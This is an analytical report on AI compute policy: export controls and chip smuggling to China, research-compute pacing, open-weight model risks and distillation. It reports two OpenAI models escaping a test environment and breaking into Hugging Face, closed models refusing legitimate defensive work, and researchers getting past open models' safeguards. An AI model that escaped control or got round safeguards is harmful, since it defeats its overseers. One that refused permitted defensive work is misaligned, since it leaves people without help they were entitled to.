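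Even if METR's estimate is right, limited compute still holds researchers back. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI may have to make researchers about ten times as productive for capabilities to improve twice as fast. Some Anthropic staff informally report a similar speed-up, of twelvefold. Researchers working ten times as fast do not make ten times the progress, partly because they need compute to test their ideas and partly because good ideas become harder to find.

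These calculations are weakest on how far labour can replace research compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, but two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. Halving research compute would slow progress by less than 27% if extra labour can easily replace experiments, but the slowdown could approach 50% if it cannot. Compute plays an even larger role in the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, where halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

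A limit on research compute would work even if every training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log what they use their chips for and restrict the share that goes to improving capabilities. In their example, that share falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. By Greenblatt's formula, this cut would slow software progress by about 42% if labour stayed the same. The company could use the freed chips to serve customers or do safety research.

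Companies would have a reason to mislabel their work, and Dean and Larsen concede that simple logs would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown. They think stricter audits could keep the error to about 6%. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. The surest definition would count everything a company does, but it would leave no exempt compute for safety research or for giving outsiders access to models.

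### The first system and later copies

The developer that first reaches a dangerous capability pays for the successful training run and the experiments that led to it. A developer that reproduces the capability years later can skip most of those experiments, use better data and methods, and buy cheaper chips. The think tank CNAS expects high costs to leave only a few companies at the frontier, but expects the cost of training a model at any given level of capability to fall by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. A model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost about $100,000.

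Chip controls can therefore delay copies but not prevent them. If defenders have ten times as much compute as a rival and efficiency improves sixfold a year, they would have about 15 months before the rival could train its own version. Over the following years the capability would spread to developers that no regulator could reasonably monitor, and protection would have to come from the kind of resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. Keeping methods secret and weights secure could lengthen the delay, since a rival that has to rediscover everything loses much of the advantage of coming second.

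A training threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP is better at identifying the first dangerous system than its copies, though Anthropic's disclosure suggests that 10^26 is already too high to identify even the first. Limits on research compute directly target the first system, because only a handful of companies can afford the experiments needed to reach a new capability.

Which restriction makes sense depends on which danger one fears most. Misuse becomes more likely as more people obtain a capability, so it is crucial how quickly others can copy it, and controls on chips give defenders more time to prepare. Loss of control could begin with the first system that is capable enough, so for someone mainly worried about that, the amount of compute leading developers use to make their models more capable matters more than the number of chips held by those behind them.

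## Whether chip export controls hold, and how far they slow China

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China, which has enough money and engineers to build frontier models. These controls are the largest real-world test of withholding an input to AI, and two administrations have tightened and loosened them several times. Their record helps to show whether a government can keep chips from a determined buyer and how much time it gains by trying.

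### Four years of changing rules

The first rule blocked chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, whose slower connections kept them within the limits. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), again citing China's military modernisation, tightened the rules to block those chips too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was much slower at arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before Washington began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. Washington relented in July, but China then restricted imports itself.

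The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have extended chip licensing worldwide, but the new administration dropped it in May, the month companies had to begin complying with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of the H200 to China. Until then, officials' default was to refuse such sales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) places the H200 just below the frontier of American chips. The licensing rule in the Federal Register caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers in the United States.

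Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that mainland China had received only about 40,000 H200s by November 2026. At the end of that month, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, described shipments of the H200's chip family as halted.

Chinese companies could still legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring anyone who knowingly supplies chips to a data centre that rents such companies more than a set amount of compute to get a licence. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count as one if they share work as a single system. The requirement also continues after the first sale, so chips bought for a permitted purpose can come under the rule when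 their use changes. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

The rule places extra restrictions on Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. But as Nanos, Patel and Sherman point out in *No Red Flags* (2026), it does not cover data centres inside the United States, which Chinese companies may still legally build and use from abroad. The rule also depends heavily on what suppliers know about their customers, and the largest known case gives little reason to trust that knowledge.

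### Megaspeed and the Nvidia hearings

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore with close ties to China. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire notes that it had no customers and very little money when Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider in November 2023. It then signed up the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence because Megaspeed was formally a Singaporean company.

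Renting those chips to Alibaba was generally legal, but moving them to China would not have been. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. American officials suspect that some of the other 50,000 went to China. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it has not said how many it found there.

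The government was slow to act. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after hearing from Nvidia's chief lawyer. The department also stalled for months on adding Megaspeed to the Entity List of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on 23 November 2026, after leaks about personal ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive made the case a scandal.

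Nvidia had long played down chip smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes the company calling it "a drop in the bucket". On 3 December, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first acknowledgement that advanced Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

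McGuire thinks the hearings' most important task was to find out how many chips went to China, but senators did not get a number. They may learn more from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Estimates of the leak

Without an official count, researchers have to estimate. They usually count in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 counts as two. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares chips by their speed at the low-precision arithmetic common in AI. This measure excludes memory and the connections between chips, which also matter for large training runs.

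Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026, using two methods. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted the total down for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and up for undiscovered cases. Epoch's central guess is that investigators have detected about a quarter of the trade, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. This method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

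The second method starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers, 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then added a share for buyers who bypass the market. This gave about 700,000. Epoch combined the two results, with more weight on the first, and reached a median of 660,000. (The combined median is close to the higher figure because both estimates have long upper tails.)

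| Chips smuggled to China, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The ranges are 90% intervals. The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch based its model of the Chinese market on CNAS's work. CNAS (2025) drew partly on 132 online listings for restricted chips, whose stock figures it described as patchy and probably unreliable.

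Two cases also make up most of the known total. Megaspeed and a case involving the American server maker Supermicro account for about 250,000 of the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but specifically claim in the indictment that only $510 million worth reached China. For Megaspeed, Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of the chips reached China.

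Trade records offer a separate check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Nanos and colleagues, whose firm SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip industry, put the value visible in such records at about $11 billion or more in 2026. They also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. At 1.25 kilowatts each, roughly what the H100s in a large Amazon cluster draw before cooling, that would be more than 1.2 million chips.

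That is within Epoch's range, though SemiAnalysis's count covers most of an additional year. Countries often record the same shipment differently in their customs data, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. SemiAnalysis infers from the machines' average price of $350,000 to $450,000 that many of them contain AI chips.

Nobody outside the smuggling trade knows how many chips have reached China undetected. Grunewald relays a November 2026 report by The Information, which cited two people, that one series of deals had moved about 240,000 banned chips into the country. If those deals do not overlap with the cases Epoch had already counted, they would nearly double its total. It is also unclear who now uses most of the smuggled chips, which matters a great deal for safety because a few thousand chips are more dangerous in a military laboratory than in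 a retailer's data centre.

China may well get more computing power by renting it than by smuggling chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* cites a forecast, made before the November rule, that China would rent foreign computing power equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

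### What China has and what it lacks

The controls can still have an effect even when many chips get past them. Epoch AI's figures imply that the AI chips in China at the end of 2025 totaled about 2 million H100-equivalents, or some 9% of the world's total. The American company Broadcom shipped about that much computing power in the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

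Chinese chips are also weaker. In a statement published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, Feith says Nvidia's best AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, new in 2026, still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Feith credits much of the gap to the controls, which cover chipmaking equipment as well as chips, so Chinese manufacturers cannot buy the machines that TSMC uses.

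How fast China can increase its own chip output is uncertain. Tao reports that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had capacity for about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory prints chips. But the figure covers all chips, most of them far simpler than AI processors, so it is a poor guide to the supply of AI chips. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry analyst, told Tao that the most advanced lithography machines are still a bottleneck. Another analyst told the newspaper that chips from Huawei and its Chinese rival Cambricon can already handle many inference tasks.

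Chinese developers have described the shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model had narrower world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less compute to train it. The company may have reasons to blame the US government for its shortcomings, but it was also admitting that its model was weaker. According to financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, another leading developer, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, Moonshot found legal chips insufficient but was able to get access to banned ones.

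But the shortage is less visible in China's AI models. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rated a group of rich democracies dominant over China in chips and cloud computing, but judged the two sides to be at parity in AI models. Either compute matters less than supporters of the controls believe, or Chinese developers have found ways to make up for part of the shortage.

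### What DeepSeek does and does not show

Critics of the controls often cite DeepSeek, which released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 a month later. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how these releases encouraged people who thought better methods had removed the need for huge numbers of advanced chips. The American Action Forum, a think tank, treats DeepSeek as a sign that technical adaptation can counteract the controls.

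DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for just under two months, using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. This is good evidence that a skilled team could approach the frontier of late 2024 with a cluster that a large Western developer would have considered small.

DeepSeek's V3 is only weak evidence that China can do without American chips, because DeepSeek trained it on the H800, which Nvidia designed to fit the limits of October 2022. The H800 matched the H100 in the arithmetic that matters for AI. Its main weakness was its connections to other chips, which DeepSeek's engineers partly offset with software. Chinese companies could buy the H800 legally until the October 2023 rule. V3 therefore shows how little the first rule restricted, but it is hardly any evidence about the later ones, because a company can use chips for years after a government stops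 further sales.

DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, which many people mistook for the cost of developing the model. The company had said that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, which can take far more compute than a final run. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them on larger clusters.

The models of 2026 do not settle the argument either. DeepSeek has released the weights of V4-Pro, and Tao notes that a widely used open-source program can run it on several Huawei systems. That makes China less dependent on Nvidia for inference, but it does not prove that the model was trained on Huawei chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models. If the researchers are right, some recent Chinese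 progress depended on chips that the controls were supposed to keep out.

Chips are needed to run AI models as well as to train them. In a brief by ICLE, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that if the controls work, much of their effect is to reduce how much AI China can run. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are not evidence against this, since a company can publish a model without having the chips to serve it widely. Limiting inference may do more than delaying training by a few months to reduce dangers that grow with the number of copies running, such as large-scale hacking.

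### Rhodium's scenarios

In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group estimates how much difference enforcement could make from now on. It divides the compute installed in the United States by the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In the first scenario, President Trump makes a deal under which Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies. In the second, the United States stops smuggling, enforces the remote-access rule and withdraws the H200 licences.

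| Scenario | US–China gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

The doubling in 2027 fits Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's compute, since halving a rival's chips doubles the gap. The doubling would set China back by about 4.6 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year, according to the lag formula from the discussion of algorithmic efficiency.

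This figure is only an illustration. The formula compares two developers, while Rhodium compares two countries whose chips are divided among many companies and uses. If Beijing gave most of a smaller stock of chips to one or two developers, they might lose nothing, and everyone else in China would have fewer chips. The formula also assumes that the rival trains its own models. It gives a lag of 12 months for a sixfold gap, but a graphic in Parekh's newsletter (2026), in *AI*, puts the American lead before the November measures at three to six months. Chinese developers' training on the outputs of American models probably explains part of the difference. The same graphic shows the lead growing to nine months, but that includes the effect of American companies' new efforts to prevent such copying.

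A chip shortage could also have a larger effect than the formula implies, because it slows the discovery of new methods. Halving research compute would slow discovery by about 27%, according to Ryan Greenblatt's formula. Methods published abroad would offset some of this slowdown.

By 2030, Chinese chip production matters as much as American enforcement. If Chinese output grows slowly, choosing strict enforcement over a deal widens the gap from 5-fold to 17-fold, a difference of about eight months by the same calculation. If output grows quickly, the choice makes a difference of less than three and a half months. Under strict enforcement, slow rather than fast growth in Chinese output also makes a difference of eight months.

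Congress is considering bills on both problems. The AI Overwatch Act would write into law, for at least 18 months, the limits on selling Blackwell chips to China, so that an administration could not loosen them on its own. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It would ban ASML from exporting any of its immersion lithography machines to China, which are less advanced than its extreme-ultraviolet ones. Congress had passed neither bill by 5 December 2026, but McGuire expects it to pass both by the end of the year.

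Even then, strict enforcement would require an administration willing to carry it out. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of its two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either.

### The missing comparison

Measuring how far the controls have slowed China requires knowing how it would have done without them, and no available case shows this. The first rule came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, so Chinese companies have never been free to buy any chip they wanted while knowing what language models could do. No unrestricted country is similar enough to China to serve as a comparison.

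The gap in compute doesn't measure the controls' effect either, because American companies have spent enormous sums on data centres and might have pulled ahead even if China had faced no restrictions. Beijing has also limited the supply of chips, restricting imports to encourage its own industry when Washington allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025. Those restrictions may have been a reaction to the controls, since a country that expects to lose a supplier has good reason to find another. Either way, what Chinese companies buy after an American rule is lifted doesn't show what they would buy in a free market.

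The brief H20 ban of 2025 is the closest thing to an experiment on whether export controls hold. In little more than a year before the ban, China had imported H20s with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, or roughly 15,000 to 18,000 a month. During the three months of the ban, smugglers brought in over $1 billion worth of chips, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch AI. Epoch converts these to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or 15,000 a month. By these estimates, smuggling supplied almost as much computing power as the ban had removed.

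That comparison makes the ban look less effective than it was. Some of the smuggled chips would have reached China anyway, because many were Blackwells, which were far better than the H20 and already illegal for Chinese companies to buy before the ban. The H20's fast memory also makes it better at inference than its arithmetic speed suggests. Still, the episode suggests that a new restriction can remove fewer chips than it covers.

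The effect on China's own chip industry is even harder to isolate. Supporters of controls point out that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. Sceptics whom ICLE cites, such as the technology analyst Ben Thompson, think the controls speed up China's effort to make its own chips, and that this will matter more if the most important advances in AI take ten years or longer. China was subsidising its chipmakers well before 2022, so the controls explain at most part of that effort, and nobody can say how much. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years may reasonably accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s in exchange for a delay now. Someone who expects them later may worry that the controls will use up American leverage before it is most needed.

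## Whether restricting model weights gives protection

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, three of the Chinese developers that American chip controls target, have published the weights of leading models, so people who could never afford to train such a model can download one. Anthropic keeps its weights on servers it controls, as OpenAI does with its best models. How much protection this gives depends on how soon an equally capable open-weight model appears and on what defenders do in the meantime.

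### What changes once weights are public

A developer cannot take back model weights once others have copied them, whereas a government that has sold a rival too many chips can stop selling more and wait for the old ones to wear out. In February 2023, Meta tried to limit its first Llama model to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum.

By releasing a model's weights, a developer also gives up several controls, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards that fail and withdraw the model. It can't do any of this with a copy running on someone else's computer.

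Safeguards inside the model are easy to remove. A model learns to refuse harmful requests in a short, late stage of training, and another short stage can undo that training, as the researchers who spent $200 on Llama 2 Chat showed. Attackers may not need to retrain the model at all. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI had a similar result with another open model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose refusals of a hacking task its testers overcame by asking again a few times. A developer who wants a safeguard to last after the weights are published probably has to leave the dangerous material out of the training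 data.

Running a model also takes far less compute than creating it. For each token it processes, a model performs roughly two operations per weight in use. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights at a time, so 100 million tokens take:

2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP

AISI allows a model 100 million tokens to attack a simulated company network, and estimates that such an attempt costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Training V3 took about 450,000 times as much compute as running it for that many tokens. A chip shortage can limit how many attacks a group runs at once, but it is very unlikely to prevent a single attack.

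The largest open models need a lot of hardware to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 20 H200 chips. Few criminals own that much hardware, but many could rent it. And models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

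### Who wants weights closed and who wants them open

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, as saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The argument is that attackers adapt faster than defenders; a ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Fasano and colleagues similarly credit Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 with giving defenders a head start, though they accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

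Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, but Delangue's company has first-hand experience of an attack. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reports that Hugging Face's staff asked Claude Opus and Fable to help analyse the intrusion, but both refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between studying an attack and launching one. The staff then got useful information from a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had adapted.

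This is the best case for openness, because the closed models' safeguards hindered a legitimate defender. It doesn't prove that weights have to be public, since Anthropic could have approved Hugging Face in advance for a version with fewer restrictions. But most future victims will not have applied before they are attacked, and a company under attack cannot wait for approval.

Researchers want weights for a different reason: some safety research involves looking inside a model or retraining it. AISI's model transparency team relies on open weights for part of its work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

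Open weights also make users less dependent on a few firms. No provider can change or withdraw a model that a hospital runs on its own machines, whereas everyone who used Fable 5 lost access to it overnight in June. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a leading model, as a writer at Just Security points out, so without open weights they can only use leading models that a provider controls.

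### How far open models are behind

Estimates of the lag range from two months to ten. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open model's weights came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the count keeps rising until someone releases a better open model.

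Epoch AI used its own general index and found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

AISI measured only hacking ability. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated networks. One network requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. From these results, AISI estimated in July that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts the network result less, because it has fewer networks than short tasks and a model may get stuck for lack of planning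 ability rather than hacking skill.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives the highest recent estimate of the gap between open and closed models, using a version of Epoch AI's index built from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but they warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. A study by Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, measured the length of hacking tasks that models could complete and found that open models were 5.7 months behind.

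| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, at release in November 2026 | General ability | 64 days |
| Raschka, on 3 December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | almost 7 months for the best open model |
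| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of hacking task | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability, many tests combined | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the lag to different end dates. AISI compares release dates, while Barry counts back from October, even though Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. With late August as the end date, the same scores give a lag of roughly four to six months, close to AISI's result.

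How far a model lags also depends on the skill tested. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out, but it did far worse than its American rivals in a joint British and American test of hacking ability, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

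A third reason is that developers can train on public tests, or on questions very like them. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers have not seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference could come from private testers running open models through outside companies that serve them badly. If the same correction applied to Raschka's index, its 64-day gap would become about four months.

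Raschka also leaves out closed models that the public cannot use. Developers may have reached the same scores months earlier with these models, which defenders with special access are using. For hacking, the most useful comparison is therefore AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December. Mythos 5 went to selected partners on 9 June. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about the same hacking ability, became available for anyone to download on 4 November, just under five months later.

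### What defenders can do in five months

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model to companies that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access and fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives equal credit to the new model and to the engineers' own better methods of directing AI models and filtering out false alarms.

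Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws across all its partners before GLM-5.3 came out in August. Finding a flaw protects no one until it is fixed, and Aspen Digital's review of the months since April concludes that defenders now find flaws much faster but have not sped up repairs to match.

Firefox's source code is public, so an attacker can read a repair before it reaches users and work out what flaw it fixes. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into attacks on its own. The researchers gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks would have let a web page steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it. The fastest attempt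 took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in compute, though the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in all, including building the test environment.

The result has limits. GLM-5.3 needed a second flaw that Mozilla did not know about to succeed against the most recent versions. The researchers reported that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. A similar effort against Google's Chrome cost another $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues don't claim to know whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

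Still, the experiment suggests that a lead of several months helps defenders mainly with old flaws. Mozilla used its lead to clear a backlog of them, and an open model released later cannot exploit those flaws on an updated browser. After that, each new repair starts a race of days between attackers trying to exploit the flaw and developers trying to ship the update. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 at its fastest can produce an exploit sooner than that. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs secret until they are ready to ship, which takes little effort and works however the attacker got the model.

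Developers of open models can also give defenders a short head start. In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards and let selected security partners use the model (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A browser maker can ship two updates in that time, but a hospital needs longer to replace an old system.

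Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, doubts that the head start mattered so much. A few weeks before "Black October", some people's name for that month's rush of serious security flaws, he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. His evidence was that little had changed in the month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by this but is "nervous about it", and now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for what will be an expensive change in how companies maintain software.

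Lambert's evidence can't settle the matter. GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had spent more than four months repairing software with Mythos, so we would expect a quiet September whether that head start had worked or had never been needed. But he is right that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Someone who can break into Firefox still has to bring victims to a malicious web page and profit from what they steal.

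### How much risk open weights add

Judging a restriction on weights requires comparing what an attacker can do with an open model to what the same attacker could do with web search or a closed model. Researchers call the difference marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse and found that most of it lacked this comparison.

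Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran one of the few early experiments, at RAND. They had small teams plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well. Experts rated how workable the plans were and found no significant difference between the two groups. However, the teams only wrote plans, and the chatbots dated from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about models three years newer.

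Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. They report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that it still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, and that it added slightly to the biology capabilities already available from open models. This is a sensible test for any developer to run, but it has a weakness as a general standard. If every developer may publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last open one, the danger can grow a lot without any model failing the test.

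The Biden administration used the same kind of reasoning in July 2024, when it found no need to restrict open models for the time being (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*). Models in 2024 could not break into a browser by themselves. It is now hard to argue that an open model gives hackers nothing beyond what they can get from web search. Ament and colleagues note that attacks like theirs used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model.

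The comparison with closed models is less clear. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, none of which blocked them. An attacker would have got the same help from a closed model with equally weak safeguards. But the developer of a closed model can fix the problem after learning of it, whereas Z.ai cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. There is no comparable public experiment on biology with the open models of late 2026, and it would be a mistake to infer the biological risk from the hacking results.

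### Copying a model through its answers

Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities even if its weights never leave the developer's server. In distillation, a rival sends the model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The training works like pretraining, except that the text comes from the stronger model. Answers that work through a problem step by step are especially useful because they contain the method as well as the result. This is one reason closed developers often hide a model's full reasoning.

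In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Fable. According to Albergotti's *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (2026), American developers regard the Chinese models as "essentially stolen goods".

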